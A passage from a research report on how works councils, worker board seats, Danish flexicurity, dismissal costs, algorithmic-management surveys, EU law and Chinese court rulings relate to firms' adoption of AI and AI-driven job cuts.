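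The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which runs from November 2025 to September 2028, should help to show whether works councils affect firms' decisions to adopt AI, the kind they adopt and how they use it. The project combines administrative records of German firms with new employer surveys.

### Influence without a council

Employees can influence their work without an elected body, and across Europe this kind of influence is associated with greater use of AI. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analyzed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI or similar tools at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

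Henseke asked what turns an occupation's exposure to AI, meaning the share of its jobs in which AI could save a lot of time, into actual use. For 28,007 employees, the model is

AI use = β₁ × exposure + β₂ × influence + β₃ × (exposure × influence) + other factors

Influence is the average of a worker's answers to four questions, such as how often their superiors consult them before setting objectives and how often they can apply their own ideas. A positive β₃ means that people in exposed occupations are more likely to take up AI if they have more influence. The model compares people within the same occupation, so the result does not simply reflect programmers having more say than cleaners.

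Exposure and influence are both measured in standard deviations. β₃ is 0.025 when influence is the only such condition in the model, and 0.016 when the model also includes education, training, job content and other conditions. Across all workers, one standard deviation more exposure goes with 4.9 percentage points more AI use. Adding and subtracting the smaller β₃ gives a rough estimate of about 6.5 points for people whose influence is one standard deviation above average and 3.3 points for people one standard deviation below.

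However, a country's average level of influence had no clear link with how readily exposure to AI turned into use, so it did not explain why some countries are ahead. Exposure turned into use much more readily in countries where more people work at computers and, allowing for that, where more of them receive training.

Henseke's result makes it less plausible that giving workers a say slows AI adoption in general, at least for tools that workers pick up themselves. It is weak evidence about works councils, because they negotiate over systems that the employer wants to impose, not over whether a worker whose boss listens to them can try a chatbot. Workers with influence may also be more confident or better-regarded employees who would have tried AI anyway.

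### Employees on the supervisory board

Worker seats on boards influence individual AI systems less directly than works councils do. Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the executives and sets their pay. The supervisory board often has to approve large investments, and it takes part in decisions such as outsourcing. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of its members. Above 2,000, they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. So worker representatives see plans early and can argue about them, but they cannot outvote shareholder representatives who vote together.

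A 1994 change in the law made it possible to measure the effect of these seats. Until then, even stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform abolished this duty for smaller corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it permanently for most older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. The two groups were otherwise alike, and there was no sign that founders had timed the founding to avoid having workers on the board. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons of works councils.

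Worker directors changed what companies spent money on but did not slow investment. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more fixed capital, with long-term capital stocks 40% to 50% larger according to a summary of the study. By contrast, hold-up theory would predict less investment if the board seats gave workers more power to claim the returns on new equipment. Output per worker was 2% to 8% higher at companies with worker directors, and wages were not measurably different. In the 2019 version of the study, these companies also outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers, with no clear effect on profits.

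More recent data point the same way on investment but are much weaker evidence. In *Economic Democracy at Work*, Scarpino used data from 2023 and 2024 to compare medium-sized and large German companies where workers held none, a third or half of the board seats. Companies with worker directors invested slightly more in capital and paid a larger share of their income to workers. Scarpino found no significant link with spending on research and development, but the sample was too small to rule one out. Because the number of worker seats depends mainly on a company's size, Scarpino was partly comparing large companies with smaller ones. That may be why Jäger and colleagues, unlike Scarpino, found no increase in workers' share of income.

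These findings apply only partly to AI. Fixed capital consists largely of buildings and machines, while most companies rent AI by the month, which counts as a running cost. A company that prefers to own its equipment and avoid outsourcing might build its own AI system sooner than others but be slower to hand its customer service to an outside AI provider. Fewer than 10% of the companies that Jäger and colleagues studied had more than 500 employees, whereas the firms with the most jobs to automate are much larger, and workers often elect half their board. Supervisory boards that approve new factories also may never review a decision to let software approve small loans.

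Researchers could still use the 1994 cutoff to study AI adoption directly, because the older corporations must keep their worker directors, while the younger ones need none unless they grow past 500 employees. They could ask companies in both groups which decisions they have handed over to AI, and when. Comparing the answers would show whether worker directors delay the use of AI and whether they change which decisions it is used for.

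## What company accounts and Danish records show about flexicurity

Denmark has low dismissal costs and strong unions. In 2025, 42% of its firms used AI, the highest rate in the European Union and about twice the average, according to Eurostat figures that Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues cite in *Who Adopts AI?* (2026). Canton suggests that flexicurity makes adoption easier. That would explain the Danish figure only if dismissal costs in Denmark really are low and firms use more AI because of them.

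### What happens when a Danish firm cuts posts

Suppose the insurer that no longer needs 200 claims handlers is Danish. It has to document its decision, notify the employees' representatives and the regional labor market council, and give each person a letter and a meeting. It also pays them during a notice period that usually grows with length of service. But no court or government office can overrule its business reasons, according to Coatanlem and Coste, and lawsuits are rare. This freedom dates from 1899, when a labor dispute of more than 100 days ended with employers accepting the workers' right to organize and unions accepting the employers' right to manage (Kreiner and Svarer, *Danish Flexicurity*, 2022).

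Denmark's dismissal rules are lenient by European standards but stricter than those in the United States. On the OECD's 0-to-6 scale of strictness, Denmark scored 1.8 and the United States 1.3 in the data that Kreiner and Svarer used, mostly from 2019. Only seven of the 36 countries scored the same as Denmark or lower. The Salaried Employees Act entitles Danish office staff to notice and to compensation for unfair dismissal, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers, and collective agreements can add conditions. An insurer cutting 200 posts at once must also follow the EU's rules on collective dismissal.

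The dismissed claims handlers get much more help than Americans would. In Denmark, a single person who earned two-thirds of the average wage has 83% of their former take-home income after three months without work, compared with 57% in the United States. Danish unemployment insurance lasts up to two years, while American insurance normally lasts up to six months. In the third year, when it has run out in both countries, other benefits provide up to 67% of the former income in Denmark and 8% in the United States. Danish unemployment insurance has a monthly cap, so an actuary would lose a larger share of their income than a claims handler.

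In return, unemployed people have to look for work and take part in programs that help them find it. A caseworker meets them within a month and may send them on a short course or to a firm for four weeks of work practice. Longer courses and subsidized jobs of up to four months typically start after half a year. Those who don't cooperate can lose benefits, and about 12% of the unemployed did at some point in 2021.

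Taxpayers cover most of this. The Danish state heavily subsidizes unemployment insurance and spends 2% of GDP on job-search help, work practice and retraining, compared with 0.1% in the United States. It also provides and funds vocational courses for employed people. Danish taxes amount to 46% of GDP, compared with 24% in the United States. Firms help fund the system through taxes, but they pay much the same whether or not they dismiss anyone.

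According to Georgieff, one purpose of dismissal law is to make employers bear part of the cost that a lost job imposes on everyone else. Danish law largely doesn't do this, so a Danish firm may profit from replacing a worker with AI even when supporting that worker costs the public more than the firm saves. But income security also gives unions less reason to fight job cuts. The American dockworkers accepted machines in exchange for a guaranteed income, and Danish workers have a similar guarantee from the state.

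Easy dismissal does not always move people into better jobs. *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), from the trade union committee TUAC, cites an OECD finding that voluntary job changes raise productivity, while forced ones largely cancel out the gain. Although IZA World of Labor's *The Danish labor market, 2000–2016* reports that most spells of unemployment in Denmark have been short, even after the 2008 financial crisis, people who find work quickly can still end up in worse jobs.

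### The price of a dismissal in company accounts

The OECD's score rates rules, not what employers actually spend. Coatanlem and Coste tried to measure the spending by examining about 250 restructuring plans at companies listed on stock exchanges. They kept to plans with more than 100 layoffs. For most European plans, the number of jobs came from a Eurofound database and the cost from the company's annual report. They then calculated

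cost in months = (restructuring cost ÷ posts cut) ÷ average yearly salary × 12

In May 2024, for example, the chipmaker Infineon announced it would cut 500 posts in Germany and reported a cost of 140 million euros, or 280,000 euros per post. The average Infineon salary was 67,000 euros, so cutting each post cost about 50 months' pay.

This result depends on both the salary and the number of posts. The 67,000 euros is an average for the whole company, not for the people who lost their jobs. If those people earned 90,000 euros, the cost per person would equal 37 months of salary. If negotiations with the union saved 100 of the posts but the total cost stayed the same, it would equal 63 months.

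Coatanlem and Coste excluded plans for which they could not find a credible cost. The national averages are based on about 140 plans and give more weight to plans that cut more jobs.

| Country | Plans used | Months of average pay per post |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 4 | 2.5 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 |
| United States | 22 | 7 |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 |
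| Netherlands | 17 | 31 |
| France | 15 | 38 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 |
| Spain | 12 | 63 |

At the average Danish cost, the insurer would spend the equivalent of 55 annual salaries to cut its 200 posts, compared with 117 in the United States and 517 in Germany. In Denmark, it would recover the money in less than six months.

The Danish average is shaky, however, because the researchers included plans with no reported cost, in effect as if they had cost nothing. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, cut 1,000 jobs in 2016 and 1,300 in 2018 without reporting any restructuring cost. Ørsted, Vestas and Coloplast reported none for their plans either. Accounting rules require companies to disclose such costs, and the researchers call the omission surprising. Novo Nordisk's 2,300 jobs count nine times as much in the average as the 252 at Alm Brand and HusCompagniet, which reported costs of 6.7 and 2.5 months.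 If half the jobs in the Danish sample were in plans without a reported cost, the other half would average 6.6 months, about the American level.

The Swiss figure is even less reliable, because it comes from a few plans over 25 years, none broken down by country. At UBS, perhaps only a third of the affected staff worked in Switzerland. The American figure may be too low because it is measured in months of total pay, including bonuses and shares, which make up less of European pay. If these made up a third of American pay, 7 months of total pay would equal 10.5 months of basic salary.

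The Italian and Spanish samples, at the other end of the table, contain many banks, telecom companies and former state monopolies, where older staff often leave on generous terms. Coatanlem and Coste write that in their own business experience Italian plans cost 24 to 30 months, about half of what they found in the accounts.

The French company Vallourec allows a cleaner comparison because it published separate figures by country. By the same method, cutting a post cost it 38 months' pay in France in 2020, between 25 and 39 months in Germany, depending on the year, and 2.3 months in the United States. Differences in how companies are run cannot easily explain such a gap within one company, so the gap between the United States and the large continental countries is real, even if the averages are rough. Denmark is almost certainly at the low-cost end, whether its true figure is 3 months or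 7.

German restructuring is also slow. Across about 170 larger plans, companies expected to take 4.3 years on average, and only 11% expected to finish within a year. Microsoft, by contrast, announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 and completed them by the end of March. But German companies are partly slow by choice. The steelmaker Salzgitter planned to shed 500 to 800 employees over ten years through early retirement alone, although it expected 30% of its workforce to retire by 2030. The software company SAP planned to cut 3,479 German posts in under four months, and found 2,800 volunteers for early retirement and 600 for a paid exit. A German company can therefore cut jobs quickly if enough of its workers are near retirement and it can afford to pay them to leave.

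### Two attempts to show cause and effect

Restructuring costs matter here only if they change what companies do with technology. Across the ten countries, technology and biotech companies spend less on research, relative to GDP, where restructuring costs more. Their research spending is 2.9% of GDP in Denmark, 1.6% in the United States, 0.6% in Germany and 0.1% in Italy. With so few countries, one company can strongly affect the comparison, and Novo Nordisk presumably accounts for much of the Danish figure. Coatanlem and Coste therefore looked for evidence of causation in a Danish reform and in a simulation of company profits.

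Modern flexicurity has been dated to reforms that began in 1994. Over eight years starting around then, private research spending rose by 125% in Denmark, 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany. But it rose about as much in Finland as in Denmark.

A bigger problem is that the reforms did not make dismissal easier. Kreiner and Svarer write that firms' freedom to hire and fire was "unchanged". Before 1994, Denmark already had easy dismissal and unemployment benefits that people could renew almost indefinitely. Unemployment reached 14% in 1993. The reforms shortened the benefit period and made job programs compulsory. If the reforms caused the rise in research at all, they did so by changing what happened to people after dismissal, not by lowering the employer's cost of dismissing them.

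The simulation isolates that cost. It uses the actual yearly revenues of American companies from 2004 to 2023, plus some German ones for the car industry, and asks what profits they would have made at American and at German restructuring costs. Every company starts with a profit margin of 10%. When its revenue falls by more than 10% in a year, it cuts staff in proportion, and the cost as a share of revenue is

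(d − a) × p × s × m/12

Here d is the fall in revenue, a is the share of staff who leave anyway (5%), p is personnel costs as a share of revenue, s is the share of personnel costs that goes to salaries, and m is the restructuring cost in months. At a software company, personnel costs are 40% of revenue, and salaries are about 80% of that. If revenue falls by 20%, restructuring costs 2.8% of revenue in the United States, where m is 7, and 12.7% in Germany, where m is 31. The American company still makes a profit that year, but the German one makes a loss.

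Averaged over all companies and years, the margins were as follows.

| Industry | At German costs | At American costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and biotech | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Software | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Computer hardware | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Cars | 9.0% | 9.8% |

Restructuring costs thus hurt most in industries where revenue swings widely, as Saint-Paul's theory predicts. But the size of the gap in software depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that software and hardware companies also dismiss 3% of their staff in normal years to bring in people with newer skills. By the formula above, these dismissals cost a software company about 2.5% of revenue each year in Germany and 0.6% in the United States, which would account for most of the gap between the two countries. Yet 5% of the staff leave every year anyway, so a real company could hire people with newer skills into those posts and dismiss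 nobody.

The simulated companies also dismiss people as readily in Germany as in the United States. Real German companies avoid dismissals where they can, as Salzgitter did. The simulation carefully calculates how far restructuring costs could reduce profits, but it can't establish Coatanlem and Coste's claim that these costs explain Europe's low spending on technology research. Like Saint-Paul's model, it leaves out job cuts that follow from a successful new process, such as AI taking over the claims department.

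Coatanlem and Coste are not neutral. Since 2023 they have campaigned for looser dismissal rules for the highest-paid tenth of European employees, and Coste belongs to one of the foundations that funded the study. But they published their calculations for each plan and acknowledged most of the study's weaknesses. Their cost figures deserve more trust than their conclusions about causes, because anyone can check the figures against the annual reports.

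### Chatbots in a country where dismissal is cheap

If dismissal law were the main barrier to job cuts from AI, the cuts should appear early in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for them in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, such as customer support, accounting and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly official records of each person's job, hours and earnings.

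About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and only 6% banned them. Where the employer did nothing, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for their job at least once. The share was 57% where the employer only provided its own chatbot, 69% where it only offered training and 76% where it only encouraged use. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one. In that group, 28% used one every day, compared with 7% of workers whose employers did nothing.

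Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but that gap predated chatbots. The researchers therefore compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. After two years, the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%. The same was true of total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. These workplaces did not dismiss more people or hire fewer beginners than others, even though young people's employment fell in several of the occupations.

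Danish employers could cut staff cheaply and had the technology, but on average they did not use it to cut staff. So if a company in a country with stricter dismissal law, such as Germany, introduces chatbots and keeps all its staff, the law may have little to do with it.

Many jobs did change. About 85% of chatbot users spent at least part of the time they saved on other tasks. Between 8% and 18% of users, depending on what their employer did, had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. About 35% of the new AI tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the way the workplace operates. Danish employers therefore also spend resources on reorganization, but in staff time instead of severance.

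The records end in December 2024 and mostly cover chatbots that workers used as tools, a use that puts few jobs at risk. Today's AI agents can finish much longer tasks alone, and a firm that hands whole decisions to them might cut staff even if a firm using chatbots did not. A new round of the Danish survey would be a good place to look for such cuts, because dismissal costs in Denmark would hardly delay them.

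### Which Danish firms adopt AI

The gap between 41% and 93% arose entirely under Danish law, so employers' choices can matter a great deal even when dismissal costs do not differ. Within an occupation, a firm's size, age, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encouraged chatbots. As in the comparison of American and European workers, some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their workers were already using them.

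Pulito and colleagues combined about 4,200 responses from surveys of private Danish firms in 2023 and 2024 with official records from 2022 on the firms and their workers. About 31% of firms used at least one of four established kinds of AI: machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. Roughly half used generative AI in 2024.

The best predictors were a firm's size and how much of its information it stored digitally, from customer feedback to production data. Firms one standard deviation higher on an index of this digital storage were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use the established kinds of AI. Firms that relied on cloud computing or had more university graduates were also more likely to use them. For generative AI, graduates outside science and engineering mattered most. The index comes from the same survey as the data on AI use, so some firms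 may have digitized their records because they were adopting AI.

Neither the share of a firm's workers in a union nor its membership of an employers' association reliably predicted its use of AI. Danish unions negotiate conditions for most workers, so a firm's own union share may be a poor measure of union power. Still, strong unions have not kept Danish firms from adopting AI. When firms named their concerns, 45% chose legal issues, 40% inadequate infrastructure and 29% the cost of buying AI.

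One detail does fit the theory that restructuring costs hold back older firms. If costly dismissal holds them back, age should matter less where dismissal is cheap. Across Europe, Canton found start-ups far ahead of comparable older firms in using AI. In Denmark, firms that use AI are about as old as those that do not, and in the chatbot survey, employers ten years older were only 1.4 percentage points less likely to encourage chatbot use. This is weak evidence, because the surveys define both AI and young firms differently.

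### Crediting the right cause

Digital records, graduates and employer support explain why some Danish firms use more AI than others. These factors cannot rule out flexicurity as a reason for Danish firms' high overall use, because every firm in the Danish surveys operates under it.

Comparisons with other countries suggest that flexicurity explains less of Denmark's AI use than the Danish figure alone implies. Sweden and Finland are also among Europe's leading adopters, and although they resemble Denmark in many ways, neither has the whole flexicurity system, according to Kreiner and Svarer. In the Netherlands, where cutting a post costs about as much as in Germany, about 34% of firms use AI. Bick and colleagues project the same share for American firms under the European definition. Denmark's share is higher, at 42%, although dismissal is at least as easy in the United States.

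Flexicurity therefore seems unnecessary for high adoption, and cheap dismissal alone does not explain Denmark's lead. Skills and digital records more likely explain the use of AI as a tool. Management probably matters too, though the Danish studies measured it only indirectly, through what employers did to support chatbot use. This evidence does not show whether flexicurity speeds up the delegation of decisions to AI.

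The Netherlands would be a good country to compare directly with Denmark, because its firms are highly digital and their restructuring costs vary widely. In the accounts that Coatanlem and Coste studied, restructuring cost Dutch companies with many temporary workers up to 20 months' pay per post, and those with mostly permanent staff 25 to 50 months' pay. Researchers could match Danish firms with both kinds of Dutch firm on size, industry, digital records, graduates and management, then ask them all which decisions AI makes without a person reviewing each case. If Dutch firms with mostly permanent staff used AI tools as much as the others but delegated fewer decisions, dismissal costs would be the likely reason. If all three groups delegated about equally, the matched characteristics would explain Denmark's lead.

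## What managers report about decisions taken by AI

Denmark has the EU's highest share of firms using AI, but that share does not show which decisions those firms have handed over to AI. Managers can report on some of them, especially decisions about workers, such as who works when and who gets a bonus. Researchers call software that automates all or part of such decisions algorithmic management.

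In the summer of 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, all at firms with at least 20 employees. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, analyzed the answers for the OECD. The survey covered 15 uses of software. Four give workers instructions, for example by allocating shifts. Seven monitor workers, and four evaluate them, for example by setting targets or sanctioning poor work. The table gives the share of firms with at least one tool of each kind, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

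| | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate | Usual number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% | 10 or more |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% | 3 to 5 |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% | 1 |

Within Europe, the share of managers who report any such tool varies little, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78%. Cutting a post costs about twice as much in Spain as in Germany, so restructuring costs do not seem to determine whether a firm has any such tool. This is unsurprising, since software that draws up shift plans need not eliminate any jobs. The United States differs from Europe mainly in how many tools each firm has. In the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers report ten or more.

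The American answers are oddly uniform, though. About the same share of firms use each kind of tool, and almost all use at least eight. American firms may buy complete packages that instruct, monitor and evaluate, but some managers may also have said yes to every question.

Managers at firms without any of these tools most often gave cost as the reason. The second most common reason was staff resistance in Japan and all four European countries, and a lack of skills in the United States. This is fairly direct evidence that workers' opposition keeps some firms from adopting software. But it relies on managers' accounts of their workers, and it does not distinguish a works council's veto from informal complaints.

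Workers' rights and privacy law may affect which monitoring tools firms choose more than whether they use any. In TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. Among firms with any monitoring tool, the shares are roughly 61% in the United States, 9% in Europe and 25% in Japan. About two thirds of the European firms therefore monitor workers in some way, but very few monitor conversations and messages. The GDPR could explain this in all four European countries, as could the works council's right to negotiate over monitoring in Germany. About 63% of all firms say they consult workers about such tools, though TUAC points out that they mostly consult managers.

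### How often the software decides alone

The OECD's adoption rates count full and partial automation together, so they cannot show how often software decides without a manager. Many of the tools counted involve no AI, and some only collect data, so a firm with an electronic time clock could count as an adopter.

In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) conclude that most AI and algorithmic management systems in European workplaces still advise managers or wait for their approval. That conclusion comes mainly from earlier research, interviews and case studies, not from a count of decisions.

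The managers' answers also suggest that software had not sidelined them. About 60% said the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and decided faster, but also because they had more autonomy. However, the sample did not include managers who had lost their jobs to software. Firms also seem more cautious where a decision could hurt someone. Across the six countries, 23% of firms use software to reward good performance and 14% use it to sanction poor performance.

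Other surveys give very different totals. In one from 2024, 42% of EU workers were subject to algorithmic management. In another, 51% said their workplace used it, while a survey of employers put the share of firms at 14.5%. Country rankings also differ. Denmark ranks first, at 70%, in the survey with the 42% average, but falls below the EU average in the one with 51%. The surveys could therefore be used to argue either that flexicurity increases delegation or that it does not.

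All these surveys also predate the spread of AI agents. The OECD has since interviewed organizations in several regions about agents, but interviews cannot establish how many firms let an agent decide alone. In a newer survey, conducted by the law firm Littler in autumn 2026, 94% of European employers used AI in personnel management or employment law, but that could mean anything from drafting a job advertisement to rejecting applicants. None of these surveys measures how often AI sets prices or places orders without review.

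### Japan's company norms

Japan is the clear outlier in the OECD survey, and its labor institutions are based partly on custom. Large Japanese companies have traditionally hired people straight from school or university, kept them until retirement and filled senior posts from within. A proposal often circulates among all the departments concerned before anyone treats it as decided. These customs apply mainly to regular employees of large firms, and far less to the many people on part-time or temporary contracts.

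Such customs could plausibly hold back algorithmic management. A section chief who has worked with the same people for 15 years has little need for a performance leaderboard. Software that makes decisions on its own also bypasses colleagues who expected to be consulted. Managers who have spent their careers earning their posts may not be eager to buy a system that does part of their job.

Japan's low use of these tools fits better with the OECD's explanation, that Japanese business is less digitalized in general, than with customs about judging and promoting people. If those customs were the main cause, Japan should lag most in evaluation tools and much less in the rest. Japanese firms use evaluation tools 31% as often as European firms, but they use instruction tools, such as software that allocates shifts, only 36% as often, and monitoring tools 48% as often. Germany is also difficult to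 reconcile with the cultural explanation, because German workers tend to stay with one employer for a long time too, yet German firms are twice as likely as Japanese ones to use these tools.

Japan's history with robots also shows that secure jobs need not stop automation. Japanese factories adopted industrial robots early, and by the 1980s they had more than factories in any other country. Long-term employment may even have helped, because workers who expected to keep their jobs had less reason to object, and growing manufacturers had other work for them. Consensus decision-making and promotion from within did not slow robots, but they could slow software that assigns and evaluates work, because it weakens managers' authority in a way that welding robots did not.

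Consensus could matter more once software is good enough to decide alone, because letting it do so would mean giving up the round of approvals. Comparing firms within Japan would help to separate the effect of custom from that of weak digitalization. Young and foreign-owned firms there often hire experienced people from outside and rely less on seniority. If they delegated many more decisions to software than traditional firms with equally good digital records, custom would be the more likely explanation.

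### Laws that require a person

European law directly limits delegation in some cases, regardless of how much it costs to dismiss workers. The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The standard example is the automatic rejection of a loan or job application. The right protects individuals, so it would cover a baker who borrows in their own name but not an incorporated bakery.

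The GDPR makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the case. De Micheli and colleagues consider relying on individual consent a problem at work, where few people can comfortably refuse their employer.

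The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the directive also contains the EU's first transparency duties for algorithms. Member countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Most European workers do not work through platforms and, as De Micheli and colleagues point out, have no equivalent protection.

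The AI Act treats most systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers as high-risk. An employer that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it and inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. The act does not require a person to make each decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A year later, Irish Legal News' *Littler Survey shows European employers face uncertain outlook* described employers as coping with missed and delayed deadlines for key EU laws. The Commission also wants to amend the GDPR, and its president has called for an initiative on algorithmic management, so the rules could loosen in some respects and tighten in others.

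The United States has no comparable national rule, and the OECD describes what it has instead as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. Even in Europe, these laws mostly concern decisions about people, so a firm can generally let AI choose suppliers or set shelf prices without human approval.

### Complying in twelve seconds

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 applications for 100 jobs, and its software proposes rejecting 900 of them. A recruiter confirms all 900 rejections in three hours, or 12 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each application would have taken 75 hours. Formally, a person has rejected every applicant, so the software has not decided alone.

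The retailer could meet the AI Act's duties in the same way. It could train the recruiter, give them the authority to overrule the software and inform the staff beforehand, and the recruiter could still spend only 12 seconds on each applicant. The effect of requiring human review therefore depends almost entirely on how carefully the recruiter has to look at each application. Three hours of review in total would hardly slow delegation, while 75 hours would wipe out much of what the retailer hoped to save.

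Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a signature alone is not enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. A rejected applicant who proved what happened at the retailer might well win a legal challenge.

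The hard part is proving it, because the applicant sees a letter from a recruiter and can't know about the 12 seconds. De Micheli and colleagues add that several authorities share enforcement with little coordination, and that workers mostly have to bring complaints one at a time.

For less serious decisions, a single click may be enough for approval. The study's examples of systems that only propose include scheduling software whose plan a manager reviews and approves before it takes effect. A manager might spend an hour adjusting the plan or approve shifts for 150 people at a glance, and either way the firm would report that a manager decides. This is one reason to treat managers' answers about who decides with caution. Surveys could ask how many proposals a manager confirms in an hour and how many they change.

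Confirming decisions made by software also makes it less clear who is responsible for them. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the most common concern. 27% could not easily follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it left workers' health poorly protected. Almost two thirds had at least one concern, and the share was highest in the United States. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, but a firm can have guidelines without anyone reviewing the cases behind the decisions.

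### Job cuts in the Littler survey

Managers have also reported job cuts, which are easier to recognize than delegated decisions. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, surveyed nearly 500 executives, in-house lawyers and personnel managers across Europe in August and September 2026. In the survey, 28% said their employers had cut staff because of AI, up from 13% a year earlier.

The jump looks less sudden alongside the other answers from 2025. Littler's *2025 European Employer Survey Report* (2025) reports that 26% of employers had already cut staff or were doing so, which suggests that the 13% counted only completed cuts. Chambers' *AI and managing political opinions in the workplace cited as challenges* gives the totals that include employers who were only considering cuts.

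| Because of actual or expected AI use | Done by 2025 | Done or in process, 2025 | Done, in process or considered, 2025 | Done by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 13% | 26% | 51% | 28% |
| Reduced hiring | 13% | 28% | 55% | 32% |

The 2026 figures are close to what we would expect if the employers already acting in 2025 had finished and few others had followed. This is only a plausible reading, because the respondents were not necessarily the same in both years. The share of European employers that reduced hiring and the share that cut staff differ by only four points. This gives little support to the idea that these employers rely mainly on attrition, since many more of them should then have reduced hiring than cut staff.

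These percentages do not represent European employers as a whole. The respondents are mostly senior people who agreed to answer a law firm's survey, and many are presumably its clients or contacts. Of these respondents, 94% use AI in personnel management or employment law, whereas only about one in six of the German companies that the Weizenbaum Institute surveyed twice used AI in human resources. Chance alone would rarely change the result by more than about five percentage points between the two years, but a different mix of countries or industries could.

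The question was also broad, covering cuts made because of "actual, or anticipated" AI use, so it included employers that dismissed people in the hope of automating their work later. Small cuts counted as much as large ones. Barry Reynolds, a partner at the firm, said that AI is generally one of many factors behind such cuts.

S&P Global (2026) instead measured the net effect of AI on staffing. It found a fairly small effect in Britain, minus 6 points, with cuts in administration, customer service and finance. Both results could be right, because many employers can cut jobs while nearly as many add them.

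Littler's figures on how many employers are reassessing jobs because of AI do not follow the ranking of countries by dismissal costs. In 2025, 79% of Italian employers had reassessed job responsibilities because of AI or were considering it, compared with 77% in Britain, 72% in Spain, 64% in France and 54% in Germany. Dismissal is expensive in Italy and Spain and much cheaper in Britain. However, changing someone's responsibilities is different from dismissing them, and each country's sample was small, with just over 400 respondents in all.

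Among European employers whose workforce measures affected existing staff, 36% reported formal legal challenges, according to LawFuel's sponsored post *AI Is Cutting Jobs And Is Now Helping Employees Sue Their Bosses* (2026). AI may be making these challenges cheaper, since 74% of all respondents saw more employees using it to prepare complaints or claims. If that continues, dismissal could become more expensive in practice without any change in the law. However, a law firm has an obvious interest in publicizing this risk.

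## What court rulings and labor contracts show about replacing workers with AI

Court rulings show what happens when workers contest job cuts, which surveys of managers seldom do. In China, several workers have sued and won after employers cited AI or automation as the reason for dismissing them. Most of them would have had no case in the United States, where the strongest limits on replacing people with machines come from union contracts.

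### Four dismissals in China

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 to check AI models' answers for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. The company later decided that AI could do the checking, offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. Arbitrators, who hear Chinese labor disputes before the courts, found the dismissal unlawful. The company went to court in August 2025, lost, and appealed. In April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court announced that the company had lost the appeal.

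A worker named Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing company since July 2009. In early 2024, the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year. Arbitrators and two courts sided with Liu, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

A Guangzhou company abolished the post of its graphic designer, Wei, after three years, arguing that AI could do the work. It told the court that it had offered Wei another design job, but it had no proof, and the claim hurt its case by showing that it still needed designers. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful, and a higher court upheld the ruling (赵, 陈 and 张, 2026, *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, "'AI replaced the post' is no shield for unlawful dismissal").

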